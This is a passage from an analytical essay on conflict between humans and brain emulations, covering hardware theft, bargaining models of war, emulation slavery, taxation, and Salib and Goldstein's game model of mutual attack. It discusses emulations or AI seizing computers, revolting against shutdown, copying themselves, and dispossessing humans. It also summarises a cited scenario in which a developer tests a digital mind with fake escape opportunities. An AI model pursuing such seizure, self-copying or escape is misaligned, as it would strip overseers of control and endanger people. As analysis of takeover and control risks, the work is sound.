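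If a deal failed, the slower side might have no chance to repair it. Emulations running a thousand times faster than humans could take a subjective month to go from a missed payment to seizing the debtor's hardware, and the dispute would last only 43 minutes of clock time. A compulsory three-day pause would give a biological judge time to hear the case, but it would feel like eight years to the emulations, and a creditor who could not pay her own hardware rent might be shut down before it ended.

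## Whether computers can be seized, and what that does to the risk of war

For an emulation, a computer is a body, a workplace and a capital asset. An emulation that loses its computer stops running, so it can't look for work elsewhere as a farmer who lost her land could. Most emulations in Hanson's scenario would rent their computers.

A group that captures a computer can run its own emulations on it as soon as their files have loaded, whereas a conquered factory is of little use without people who know how to work it. The risk of war between groups of emulations therefore depends heavily on whether owners can keep control of their computers.

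### Eckersley and Sandberg's conditions for a safe arrival

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which different parts of the research succeed. It also seems to depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

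Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If each emulation needed 10,000 to 40,000 chips, a world that used all of its 20 million H100-class chips for emulation could run 500 to 2,000 emulations. If the first good scan came after the number of chips needed had fallen a thousandfold, the same stock could run 500,000 to two million. Lawmakers would have years to adjust in the first case and perhaps only months in the second.

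Slow processors also limit what an intruder can do with stolen computing time. Suppose an owner takes three hours to notice an intrusion and cut the power. An intruder running at five times human speed would get 15 subjective hours, compared with more than four months at a thousand times human speed. But scarce machines are worth more to steal. A cluster big enough to run one emulation would be a tempting target, though there would be few such clusters and their owners could afford good guards.

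Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. For example, scans could pile up in storage while researchers still lack a working model. When a model finally worked, they could start thousands of different people instead of one, and many clans would share the advantage of being early. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. It would fail if one company owned all the scans, or if computing were so expensive that only a handful could run. Computing is more likely to be that expensive if emulation comes early, as Eckersley and Sandberg would prefer.

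The paper's condition about property in CPU cycles, the elementary steps of a processor's work, bears most directly on war. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their rights to these cycles, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal. One of the several scenarios the paper explores is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm.

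Their advice on openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If so, publishing the technology would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing might make it more dangerous. They find some arguments that the computers can be secured, and tentatively favour open science and open-source software.

How much that "tentatively" matters depends on the stakes. If openness does four times as much harm when computers are insecure as it does good when they are secure, it is worth the risk only if the chance of secure computers is above 80%. Developers could also publish later if computers turned out to be secure, but they could not take back code they had already released. This favours waiting, unless secrecy gives one group a dangerous lead in the meantime.

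The early arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg would prefer now looks unlikely. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* puts emulation decades away unless artificial general intelligence comes first, in which case it might follow several years later. By then, processors would be fast and other AI would already be good at attacking computers. A poster on the Orion's Arm forum argues that a highly competent AI would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation. But owners could also use AI to guard their machines, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

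### Conquest that leaves the machines running

Massacring a human population destroys a country's economic production. Bostrom and Shulman argue that hacking or replacing a digital population while leaving its hardware intact would instead transfer that production to the conqueror, making such attacks more tempting.

In the bargaining model used earlier, newcomers gain by fighting when p(1 − d) is more than their present share, where p is their chance of winning and d is the fraction the fighting destroys. Capturing machines intact makes d smaller. The table keeps p at 0.4 and changes only d. Its last column uses Powell's condition for when a weakening side is sure to attack a rising one.

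| Fraction destroyed | What newcomers can expect from a fight | Newcomers' shares that both sides prefer to fighting | Rise in newcomers' chance of winning that makes incumbents attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.70 | none is large enough |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.52 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.43 | more than 0.053 |

Newcomers with a share of 0.35 would keep the peace if a war destroyed half or a fifth of everything, but would gain by fighting if it destroyed only a twentieth. The range of peaceful divisions is exactly as wide as the fraction destroyed. When war would destroy little, a small misjudgement of the other side's strength, or a small change in strength after both sides have agreed, is enough to put a division outside that range.

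Better security can reverse this by making attacks fail. But in the table, anything that lowers the newcomers' chance of winning raises the incumbents' chance by the same amount, which might tempt the incumbents to attack instead. If both sides have good security, the model changes, because the chance of winning then depends on who attacks.

Suppose newcomers win 20% of the time if they attack, incumbents win 40% of the time if they do, and a fight destroys 5% of everything. Newcomers can expect 0.19 of the original total from attacking, and incumbents 0.38. Neither side expects to gain by attacking if the newcomers' share is between 0.19 and 0.62, which includes 0.35.

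If computers were easy to seize, newcomers might win 60% of the time by striking first, and incumbents 80% of the time. After the war's losses, newcomers could expect 0.57 of the total from striking first and incumbents 0.76. These shares add up to 1.33, so no peaceful division could give both sides as much as they expect from striking first. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about its strength, because each would do better by attacking before the other does. If the war destroyed half of everything, the same chances would give 0.3 and 0.4, and many peaceful divisions would satisfy both sides.

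Owners could try to make conquest unprofitable again by building machines that erase their data or burn out when captured. Attackers might doubt that an owner would destroy her own wealth and every emulation running on the machines. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but it could go off by mistake.

The threat of death may deter some emulations less than it deters humans. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people who attacked would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its dead on new hardware built from captured resources, so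 its members would see the loss as no worse than the copying and deletion that happen every day. In an economy that doubled every month, growing back from a tenth of its former size would take a little over three months.

The example depends on finding people who would accept deletion so calmly. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. But he notes that the survey asked only about a copy that continues the person's own life, while a soldier who dies for her clan leaves behind copies that have been living their own lives. He thinks some people would still accept deletion for the sake of their values, as soldiers now accept death, and employers or armies would need only a few such people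 to copy.

### Whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage

Unlike an attack on territory, an attack on computers can use one flaw to seize many machines at once. Suppose there are a thousand data centres, each with a 1% chance of being seized in a given month. If they all run different software and the risks are independent, the attacker can expect to take about ten and has practically no chance of taking half. If they all run the same software, the attacker has a 1% chance of taking all of them. The average loss is the same, but only shared software gives the attacker a chance of winning a war with a single attack. If the attacker could try every month for two years, that chance would reach 21%. Bostrom and Shulman think much of the expected damage from cyberattacks might come from rare disasters of this sort.

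Members of a clan would also share weaknesses in their minds. Anyone holding a copy of an emulation could test threats, lies and bribes on it until something worked, then use the same method on all the other copies. This complicates Shulman's suggestion of preventing disloyalty by staffing an army or police force with copies of a trusted emulation and regularly replacing each with a fresh copy of the same saved state, before experience can change its loyalties. Such guards would be hard to recruit into a slow conspiracy, but they would all share any weakness in the saved state, and each replacement would have it too.

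The speed of repair also matters. Suppose attackers find a usable flaw every hundred days on average, and engineers take ten days to repair each one. Attackers then have a way in about 10% of the time. If emulations did both jobs a thousand times faster, attackers would find a flaw about every two and a half hours and engineers would repair it within fifteen minutes, so the figure would still be about 10%. But if a biological human had to approve each repair and took one calendar day to do it, about ten flaws would be open at any time. Speed would then help attackers far more than defenders, unless owners let fast emulations change critical software without human approval, which has its own dangers.

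Experience with today's software cannot settle how easily intruders could seize a computer that runs emulations. Ordinary computers have to open files from strangers and run programs from many companies, while a machine built only to run emulations could avoid most of that. If its software rarely changed, engineers might eventually find nearly all the flaws. But the emulations on it would still have to deal with clients and colleagues, any of whom might trick or bribe them into letting an intruder in.

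The threat of retaliation could deter some attacks that security would not stop, if victims could tell who had attacked them. Bostrom and Shulman are unsure whether cyberattacks will become easier or harder to trace, but they expect peace to be less stable if tracing gets harder.

### Stolen copies

A thief can also copy an emulation without touching the machine it runs on. The original keeps working and may never find out, while the copy wakes up on someone else's computer. Bostrom and Shulman compare this to kidnapping and human trafficking. The captor could make the copy work without pay. Each time it refused, the captor could restart it from the same file and try another threat or story until one worked.

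Her clan would suffer too. If a clan had a million copies of an engineer at work, each paying it a fee worth 5% of her running cost, the fees would cover the running costs of 50,000 more copies, or pay for training the next version. A pirate who offered the same engineer without the fee could undercut the clan everywhere. Bostrom and Shulman warn that much of a state's wealth might consist of such skills, so a single theft could destroy it. Shulman expects the temptation to pirate to be greater than for any software today, because businesses would spend a much larger share of their budgets on emulated labour.

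The first emulations would be slow to steal, because sending even one petabyte of working state over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours. The thief would then need a huge cluster to run the copy. As computing became cheaper, more people could run stolen files, including those stolen early and stored, even if the owners had since improved their security.

Theft of emulation files would hurt later clans more than early ones. An early clan that lives on rent from its machines would lose little if someone copied its founder's old file, but a later clan whose only asset is its superior training could lose its whole livelihood to copying. Later clans would therefore have a strong interest in laws against copying, even while they resented the laws that protect early clans' hardware.

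### The power to switch newcomers off

If early emulations own the computers that later ones run on, the later ones depend on them for survival, even when the two groups are in dispute. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis that closely fits this case. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Vulnerability is a matter of degree for Chomanski. Someone with many independent suppliers is less vulnerable than someone with one, so Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a single central protector.

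A newcomer who could move between a hundred rival data centres would have little to fear from any one owner. Being able to move would protect her much less if the owners acted together, or if the owner she was leaving could refuse to hand over her file.

Owners can switch off the emulations that rent their computers, which makes strikes and rebellions less likely to succeed because an owner can stop the participants before they act. Switching off workers costs an owner least when saved copies can replace them at once, because otherwise the computers stand idle and earn no rent.

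It also gives tenants a reason to seize the machines. A newcomer with a secure share weighs it against what she might win, but one who expects to be switched off tomorrow has nothing to lose, so any chance of winning is worth taking. The owner knows this and so has a reason to switch her off without warning. If the machines are also easy to seize, each side does best by moving first, as in the example where no division could keep the peace.

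Shulman and Hanson argued about such an eviction in 2008. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice running on Google's servers. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and copies of a man named Bob, trained in the new language, offer to do the work for less. Shulman asked whether the Alices would accept eviction peacefully, or use politics and violence to get the capital they needed to survive. They might also find allies among the many other emulations who expected the same fate. He concluded that owners would probably lose their property unless they could reliably make whole clans accept deletion, and that anyone with that ability could also use it to take over the world.

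Hanson answered that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and extreme inequality without totalitarian rule. He suggested several ways for owners to reduce the risk of revolt. They could introduce better workers gradually, spread copies that would become obsolete at the same time across distant machines, and train each clan in several skills so that it never lost all its work at once. They could fit machines with devices to track and disable them, and put a worker's other copies in charge of switching her off.

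Hanson also thought that owners might have to promise obsolete emulations a retirement at slow speed, though he expected societies that could do without such promises to have an advantage. Keeping the promise would be cheap, since slow emulations cost little to run. A million retired Alices running at human speed would cost as much as a thousand Alices working at a thousand times that speed. An Alice who believed the promise would have something to lose by rebelling. But she would have to go on believing it for a long time, since her retirement would depend on the same owners, or on whoever had taken the machines from them.

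Most of Hanson's measures would make it harder for tenants to organise, which seems a realistic aim and requires far less than total control. The disabling devices are riskier because an owner who can shut down a million machines from one place gives rebels, rival owners and foreign states a single target, and whoever captured it would have the same power over every tenant.

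## Biological humans and emulations: who could take what from whom

Biological humans would be the first owners of those machines. They would start with nearly all the property and political power. In Hanson's scenario, they soon lose their wages and become a minority, and they keep only their titles to land, shares, bonds and patents.

Caplan, otherwise one of Hanson's harshest critics, sees nothing sad in this. In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, he imagines foragers and subsistence farmers owning 90% of the industrial world's assets, and argues that nobody would call them marginalised. In a later Econlib post, he asks whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars. Hanson agrees that humans could own most of the emulation economy "for a while". How long that lasts depends on how much they spend and whether anyone takes what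 they have left.

### How quickly humans' share would shrink

Suppose humans own 90% of all wealth when the economy starts doubling every month, and emulations own the other 10%. Everyone earns the same return. Emulations reinvest all of theirs, while humans spend a fraction f. After n months, the ratio of human wealth to emulation wealth is

9 × 2^(−fn)

| Fraction of returns that humans spend | Humans' share after 12 months | Humans' share after 24 months | Growth in humans' own wealth over 24 months |
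|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 63% | 3.2 million times |
| 25% | 53% | 12% | 260,000 times |
| 50% | 12% | 0.2% | 4,100 times |

Humans grow enormously richer in every row, but their share falls. It would take some effort for them to end up in the bottom row, because ordinary spending would barely reduce their wealth. A household with $500,000 in stock would gain another $500,000 in the first month. If it kept spending $5,000 a month, it would end up almost exactly as rich as if it had started with $495,000 and spent nothing.

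People with small savings are in more danger, because a few weeks' savings could determine whether someone without wages becomes a millionaire or destitute. If savings double every month, someone who starts with $6,000 and spends $5,000 at the end of each month has $7,000 left after one month, $9,000 after two and about $4.1 million after a year. Someone who starts with $4,000 and spends the same amount runs out of money in the third month.

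These calculations assume that people own a share of whatever is growing. A house in a town with no jobs, for example, might earn nothing. Wages might also disappear before fast growth begins. At today's pace, with the economy doubling every fifteen years, assets would return a little under 5% a year. To live on that return, a household would need assets worth about 21 years of its spending, and few households have that much.

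### Why emulations might leave human property alone

Hanson hopes that humans would become the retirees of the new world. In the passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he points out that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, although retirees produce little and could not defend themselves well. This is partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that workers also rely on, and partly because many retirees are somebody's parents. Hanson admits that the comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to retire and emulations don't expect to become human. But emulations would have retirees of their own, who would be vulnerable in much the same way.

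The legal half of this argument is the stronger one, and a simple calculation shows how far it goes. Suppose the clans that own property divide up everything humans own, in proportion to what each clan already has. There is some chance k that the seizure sets off a wider collapse of property rights and the clans lose everything too. If humans own a fraction h of all wealth, success multiplies each clan's fortune by 1/(1 − h). The clans gain on average only if

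k < h

When humans own 63% of all wealth, the clans would gain by robbing them unless they thought a collapse more likely than not to follow, but once humans own only 0.2%, a one in 500 risk of collapse is enough to deter the clans. Humans would therefore become safer from other owners as their share shrank, and would be in the most danger in the early months, when they still had most of the wealth.

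But the calculation only covers emulations with something to lose, and most emulations in Hanson's scenario own next to nothing. They would still suffer if the power stations and payment systems stopped working, but they would not mind other people losing their property titles. The clans with investments would have to respect human property themselves and restrain everyone else.

A court could also cancel only the property titles of people with human bodies, in which case retired emulations might feel quite secure in theirs. Singling out humans would be harder if humans and emulations held shares in the same funds and lent to each other, which may be why Hanson makes his hope conditional on shared or closely connected systems.

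His other condition, that emulations keep direct social ties to humans, looks harder to meet. If a mother phones every Sunday and her emulated son runs at a thousand times human speed, he experiences about 19 years between calls. Emulations raised after the human era might have no human relatives to hear from.

### Owners whom nobody needed

In a short Econlib summary of his objections, Caplan calls the humans in Hanson's scenario "true rentiers", because they would contribute nothing to the economy while owning most of it. He thinks that if emulations have ordinary human minds, they will probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans to meet them, because they would live so fast that even a small risk of conflict would soon add up.

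Some historical precedents support him. Farmers pushed foragers off most of the land worth farming, and European colonists later did the same to both. But the people displaced had little standing in the newcomers' courts, whereas humans would have written the laws emulations live under.

Legal title has not always protected owners from losing their property, however. In 1887 the United States passed the Dawes Act, which divided Native American reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Many of the new owners then lost their plots through sales and unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native American landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million, mostly by lawful means.

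The Portuguese Inquisition is an even more awkward case for Hanson, because it damaged commerce that Portugal depended on. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, quote a historian's account of how it pursued merchants of Jewish descent, who were often wealthy, and took all their assets. Anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, so foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders. The king and the nobility could do little about it. The Inquisition used what it seized to find more victims, while other people bore most of the losses. An emulation army or tax office that lived on confiscated human property would be in the same position.

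### Taking it by tax

Wealth could pass from humans to emulations without anyone breaking the law. In *Em Redistribution*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks what would happen if emulation cities included humans in their ordinary welfare systems. A typical emulation would be poorer in financial terms than the poorest human, so a system that redistributes from rich to poor would move wealth from humans to emulations.

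The system might account for the higher cost of living in a human body. But Hanson thinks it might then encourage or even require people who need aid to become emulations, who would be cheaper to support. If it required this and scanning destroyed the brain, a destitute human would have to choose between going without aid and giving up her body.

Redistribution based on individual income would also move money from the descendants of less successful humans to those of the most successful. The most successful people would found huge clans whose members were mostly poor, while ordinary people might pay to create a few emulations of themselves and leave them comfortably off.

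In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. If humans and digital minds all received the same basic income, fast copying could push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If officials instead gave money wherever it would do the most good, nearly all of it would go to digital minds. Humans could keep their payments only if the law limited copying or favoured humans over beings with at least as good a claim.

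A tax on humans' investment returns would reduce their share exactly as spending does. At a 25% tax rate, humans who started with 90% of everything and spent nothing would have 12% after two years.

Hanson expects most taxes to be modest, because he expects individual incomes to be less unequal among emulations than among people today. War could raise taxes, however. Over the past two centuries, he writes, large rises in top tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate rose from 15% to 67% in 1917. After allowing for such wars, researchers found no link between these rises and a country's wealth, its democracy or the ideology of its ruling party. Hanson treats this as weak evidence, but it suggests that a human investor should worry about large wars between emulation cities, even if no one is hostile to her.

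In the same post, Hanson expects little redistribution from one generation of emulations to the next, and none of any size from giant clans to tiny ones, because states today redistribute little between generations or nations and almost never take from large families to help small ones. Humans would be exposed to redistribution because the law might count them as rich individuals in the same city as poor ones. Sharing a legal system with emulations would thus protect their property titles but make humans easier to tax, and separate legal systems would do the reverse.

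Humans might try to vote against such taxes while they still could. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that democracy spread through competition rather than moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. If he is right, a state gains nothing by letting people who neither work nor fight keep political power, and humans' votes could become worthless while their shares were still valuable.

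### Whether humans would enslave emulations

Biological humans would have the first chance to take from emulations, because they would initially own the computers, choose whose brains to copy and decide the conditions each copy woke up in.

Caplan thinks that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. He argues that neither most people nor the law would see emulations as human, so owners would do whatever was most profitable. In another Econlib post, he predicts that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. Owners would copy docile people because they would cost less to control. Slaveholders once sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", but emulation owners would not need to because they could choose whose brain to copy.

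His most interesting argument is that a slaveholder could find out how much an emulation can do, whereas with a biological human he has to guess. If a slaveholder threatens to kill everyone who produces less than the best tenth, he has to kill nine in ten. With emulations, he could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and punish every later copy that did worse.

Caplan is not disturbed by this prospect, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that sufficiently accurate ones would be. They propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of, chiefly to keep digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste". If they are right about consciousness, the outcome Caplan considers good for humans would involve more slaves than have ever lived.

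Hanson answered with a review of the economics of slavery, *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. He separates several rights that a slaveholder might own: control over a person's actions, income and pain. Masters used all three fully in galleys, mines and cotton fields. Slaves in skilled or domestic work more often kept some of their earnings and chose how to do the job, because motivation mattered more and sabotage was easier. Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for most emulation jobs because they would be complex. Ordinary debt would give an investor most of what slavery could.

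He also argues that slaves were a minority even where slavery was common, and puts their share at about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that the review was too quick, and that some of its statements were wrong and others open to dispute. The figure for the South is too low, since slaves made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860.

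The historical share may not matter much because, as Hanson points out, an owner could fill a whole industry with copies of one productive enslaved emulation. Copying also weakens consent as a safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person who agreed to terrible conditions could be copied into an enormous underclass.

Caplan and Hanson disagree most sharply about whether fear makes people good at difficult work. Caplan's best example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He adds that other Soviet and Nazi slaves produced little because their camps existed mainly to crush enemies. Hanson replies that emulations would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and asks who thinks torture would improve such people's work. Caplan says it would, if they could not quit.

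Human owners would find it difficult to supervise emulations. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey calculates that an owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their time, like the crews of the longest sailing voyages. A company whose managers had to wait for human approval would lose to one whose managers did not. But the owner could use emulated overseers, as plantation owners used hired ones, so the slowness of human supervision protects emulations from their owners more than from each other.

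Enslaving emulations may also bring little profit. An owner who enslaves a worker saves the difference between her wage and the cost of running her. If competition has pushed wages to 1% above that cost, the owner saves about 1% of the wage, and loses even that if she works slightly worse or needs a guard. If wages are 50% above cost, the owner saves a third of the wage. Owners would therefore have the strongest incentive to enslave emulations in the early years, before copying had driven wages down, when emulations would also have the fewest allies.

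Hanson's remaining defence is that someone has to volunteer. In his summary of the debate on Overcoming Bias, he notes that the first scans would destroy the brain. Unless someone kills them against their will, the first people scanned must believe that an emulation is a person and that others will treat it decently. This makes it unlikely that the project would begin as slavery, but whoever owns the files ten years later could still enslave the emulations.

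A project could also do without a volunteer who expected to wake up as the digital mind. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds such a mind, Emma, from averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. After the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error, she can think coherently. Because she was averaged from so many people, she is nobody's continuation and has no house, heirs or old friends to speak up for her.

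The company then makes her safe. It lets her believe she has escaped and offers her a chance to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she takes it, the company erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It resets her before she has run for a hundred subjective years, because her performance declines after that. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just napped after a nice holiday. By the time she goes on general sale, the testing has taken about ten billion subjective years.

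Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this story, including the destruction of copies, deception, brainwashing, confinement and unpaid work. They conclude that developers should wait until they know how to make such a mind safe by decent means. They do not say that this is impossible, or predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten wrongs.

The case is useful here because most of what the company does to Emma is meant to protect humanity. The more people believe Caplan's forecast of dispossession, the more of this treatment they will accept, and any emulation that learned of the treatment would have a much better reason to dispossess them.

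### Turning attack into trade

Salib and Goldstein model this kind of mutual fear as a game between humans and artificial general intelligences with their own goals, but emulations could take the place of the AGIs. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. An attack is any attempt to permanently disable the other side, so it includes shutting emulations down, rewriting their goals or controlling them completely. In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the emulations'.

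| | Emulations attack | Emulations leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **Humans leave emulations alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 2,000 between them, when they could have had 6,000 if neither had attacked.

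Several obvious remedies fail. Threats of punishment would not deter emulations that already expect humans to shut them down. A law against shutting them down would take as much from humans as it gave emulations, so emulations would expect humans to repeal it. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court able to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose smaller promises. They would let the other side own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as companies already can. An emulation might then design a vaccine in return for some computing time. In their example, each side gets 3 from a deal that both honour and 1 if there is no deal. Attacking could bring in 5,000, but only once, whereas the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001.

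The result is sensitive to the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the lower value that people put on distant or uncertain gains, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if there is one chance in a thousand, before each new deal, that trade will end for good, the expected total from trading is only 3,000, however long the players are willing to wait, and attacking yields more. Trading yields more only if that chance is below 0.06%.

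Mutual attack also remains possible when trade is worth more than 5,000, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. At 10,000, that limit rises to 83%. Contract rights would therefore give the two sides a reason to trust each other, but peace would still depend on whether they did.

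There is some evidence that trade helps create it. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is especially relevant because its subjects only owned assets. Owning shares in each other's companies might change the politics of emulations and humans in the same way.

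### What humans would have to sell

The game works only if each side has something the other wants to buy. Humans would start with plenty of land, power stations and computers. But Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in existing resources ends once they have changed hands. After that, peace depends on the value of human work.

They think this could last longer than people expect, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 in billings. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300, so she hires him even though she is faster. Likewise, a mind that can do everything better than a human may still hire humans if doing the job itself would use up something scarcer.

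Chips might be the scarce resource. Humans don't need any, so they could maintain server racks and free the chips for more valuable work. If energy is scarce instead, humans would compete with emulations for it, because their bodies need energy too. The stronger side would then do better to seize the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark."

The first emulations would have good reason to hire humans. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, as estimated earlier, a human could do almost any job for less. Humans would also use far less energy, since a human body runs on about 100 watts, while 20,000 H100-class chips draw about 14 megawatts. But as hardware became cheaper, humans would lose some of this advantage and emulations could multiply. Trade would therefore do less to keep the peace as emulations became more numerous and powerful.

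In Hanson's scenario, humans have already passed that point and live on rent and dividends. Their position is weaker than it sounds, because an emulation that rents a computer from a human gets only the use of the computer, which it could also get by taking it. Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax foreign companies or non-citizens into ruin, because doing so would end the benefits of dealing with them. But a government of emulations could tax retired humans to the limit and lose very little.

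### A ten-thousandth of everything

If humans cannot count on being useful, they might settle for being cheap. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources between humans and digital minds that get far more wellbeing out of each dollar:

| | Digital minds | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 100% |
| B | 100% | nothing |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Someone who wanted only the greatest total wellbeing would prefer B, but would find C about 99.99% as good. An ordinary human would prefer A, but might find C more than 90% as good, because digital minds would make the world so rich. At Hanson's growth rate, with the economy doubling every month, 0.01% of it would match today's entire economy after a little over 13 months and be about 1,700 times that size after two years.

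C is therefore a good deal for anyone who fears losing everything. A human who values C at 90% of A should prefer it to a gamble on A that carries more than a 10% chance of getting nothing. Humans who expected the law to keep protecting their property would be less interested, since the thriftier humans in the earlier table still had 63% of the world's wealth after two years without needing anyone's agreement.

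Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the bargain would be hard to keep. Before emulations exist, humans hold everything but have nobody to make an agreement with. Afterwards, they depend on the goodwill of a population that outnumbers and outpaces them. This is Powell's commitment problem, with about as large a shift in power as one could imagine. The billions of emulations who came later might disregard a promise made by the first thousand, because they never agreed to it.

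The small size of the share helps with some of them. By the earlier rule, clans with property would gain from seizing 0.01% only if they thought the chance of wrecking their own property titles was below one in 10,000. But a small group that kept everything it seized would gain 1,700 times the size of today's world economy. The bargain would fail if even one such group could get past the guards.

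Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to do the same. They compare this to the protection that societies already give some minorities with expensive needs, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They are less comfortable with the method, because people who accept that parents teach children to respect their elders might still object to breeding children who cannot do otherwise. Humans might not have this option with emulations, because an emulation comes with the motives of the person scanned. Humans could select trustworthy people to copy but could not design the copies to be loyal.

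### If other AI does the work

All of this changes if ordinary AI outperforms both humans and emulations, which now seems the more likely order of events. Emulations could not take humans' jobs, because neither group would have many. Humans would have little reason to enslave an emulation when the same chips could run a thousand or more copies of a better worker. The two groups would instead conflict over property and legal status.

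Existing fortunes would probably last longer in such a world. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that money is surprisingly bad at buying the best labour today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. The company started two years before SpaceX and had much more money, but still fell far behind. If anyone could rent first-rate talent by the hour, a rich owner would no longer lose to a poorer rival with better people, and later emulations would lose their one supposed advantage over earlier ones.

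The legal standing of emulations would determine who the owners were. Suppose a widow with two children and an estate worth $2 million has her brain scanned at 70, and the scan destroys it. If the law treats her as dead, her children inherit and her emulation wakes up with nothing. If it treats her as having survived, she keeps the money and her children may never inherit. Millions of families could have this dispute between human heirs and emulated parents. Many of the heirs would be undecided about which rule they wanted, because they would hope to inherit first and be scanned later.

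But once early emulations had secured their estates, they would have much in common with human owners. Both would live on investments they had made before the new economy began and could not earn back if they lost them. Both would also lose if a government taxed old fortunes to support people who arrived later. Early emulations would remember human life and might still have human children. They could be useful allies to human owners, since they could follow events at the speed of the emulation economy and defend property rights there. Their opponents would be later emulations with no inheritance, perhaps joined by humans who had owned nothing when their wages stopped.

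An alliance between humans and early emulations would hold on taxes and inheritance but might break over personal rights. Early and later emulations both need laws against deleting them, copying them without permission or treating them as equipment. If humans refused to pass such laws, early emulations would have to side with later ones, even if their investments lost some value. Humans who wanted early emulations to help protect human property would therefore have good reason to recognise their personal rights first.

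## Rules that could settle the conflict or freeze it

An emulation with full personal rights would presumably be free to vote and to have children. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, uses a thought experiment to show why a mind that can copy itself cannot have both rights. A machine announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can disprove it. It cites a Supreme Court ruling that calls procreation a basic civil right, and demands to copy itself, which is its only way to reproduce. The copies then want to be counted when seats in Congress are apportioned, and eventually to vote. Granting these demands would overwhelm the system of government, so Calo asks which right the law should take away.

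### When voters can copy themselves

If an emulation costs $1 per subjective hour to run and needs ten subjective minutes to vote, a clan could add a million votes to an election for about $167,000 and delete the voters afterwards. On the first hardware, at $40,000 an hour, the same votes would cost nearly $7 billion, so democracies would have some time to prepare. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds.

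The table compares four rules in a small country with a million human voters and two emulation clans. Each clan starts the year with 1,000 members. Where the law allows it, one clan doubles every two months and the other every month. The figures show votes at the end of the year.

| Rule | Humans | Slower clan | Faster clan | Each copy in the faster clan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
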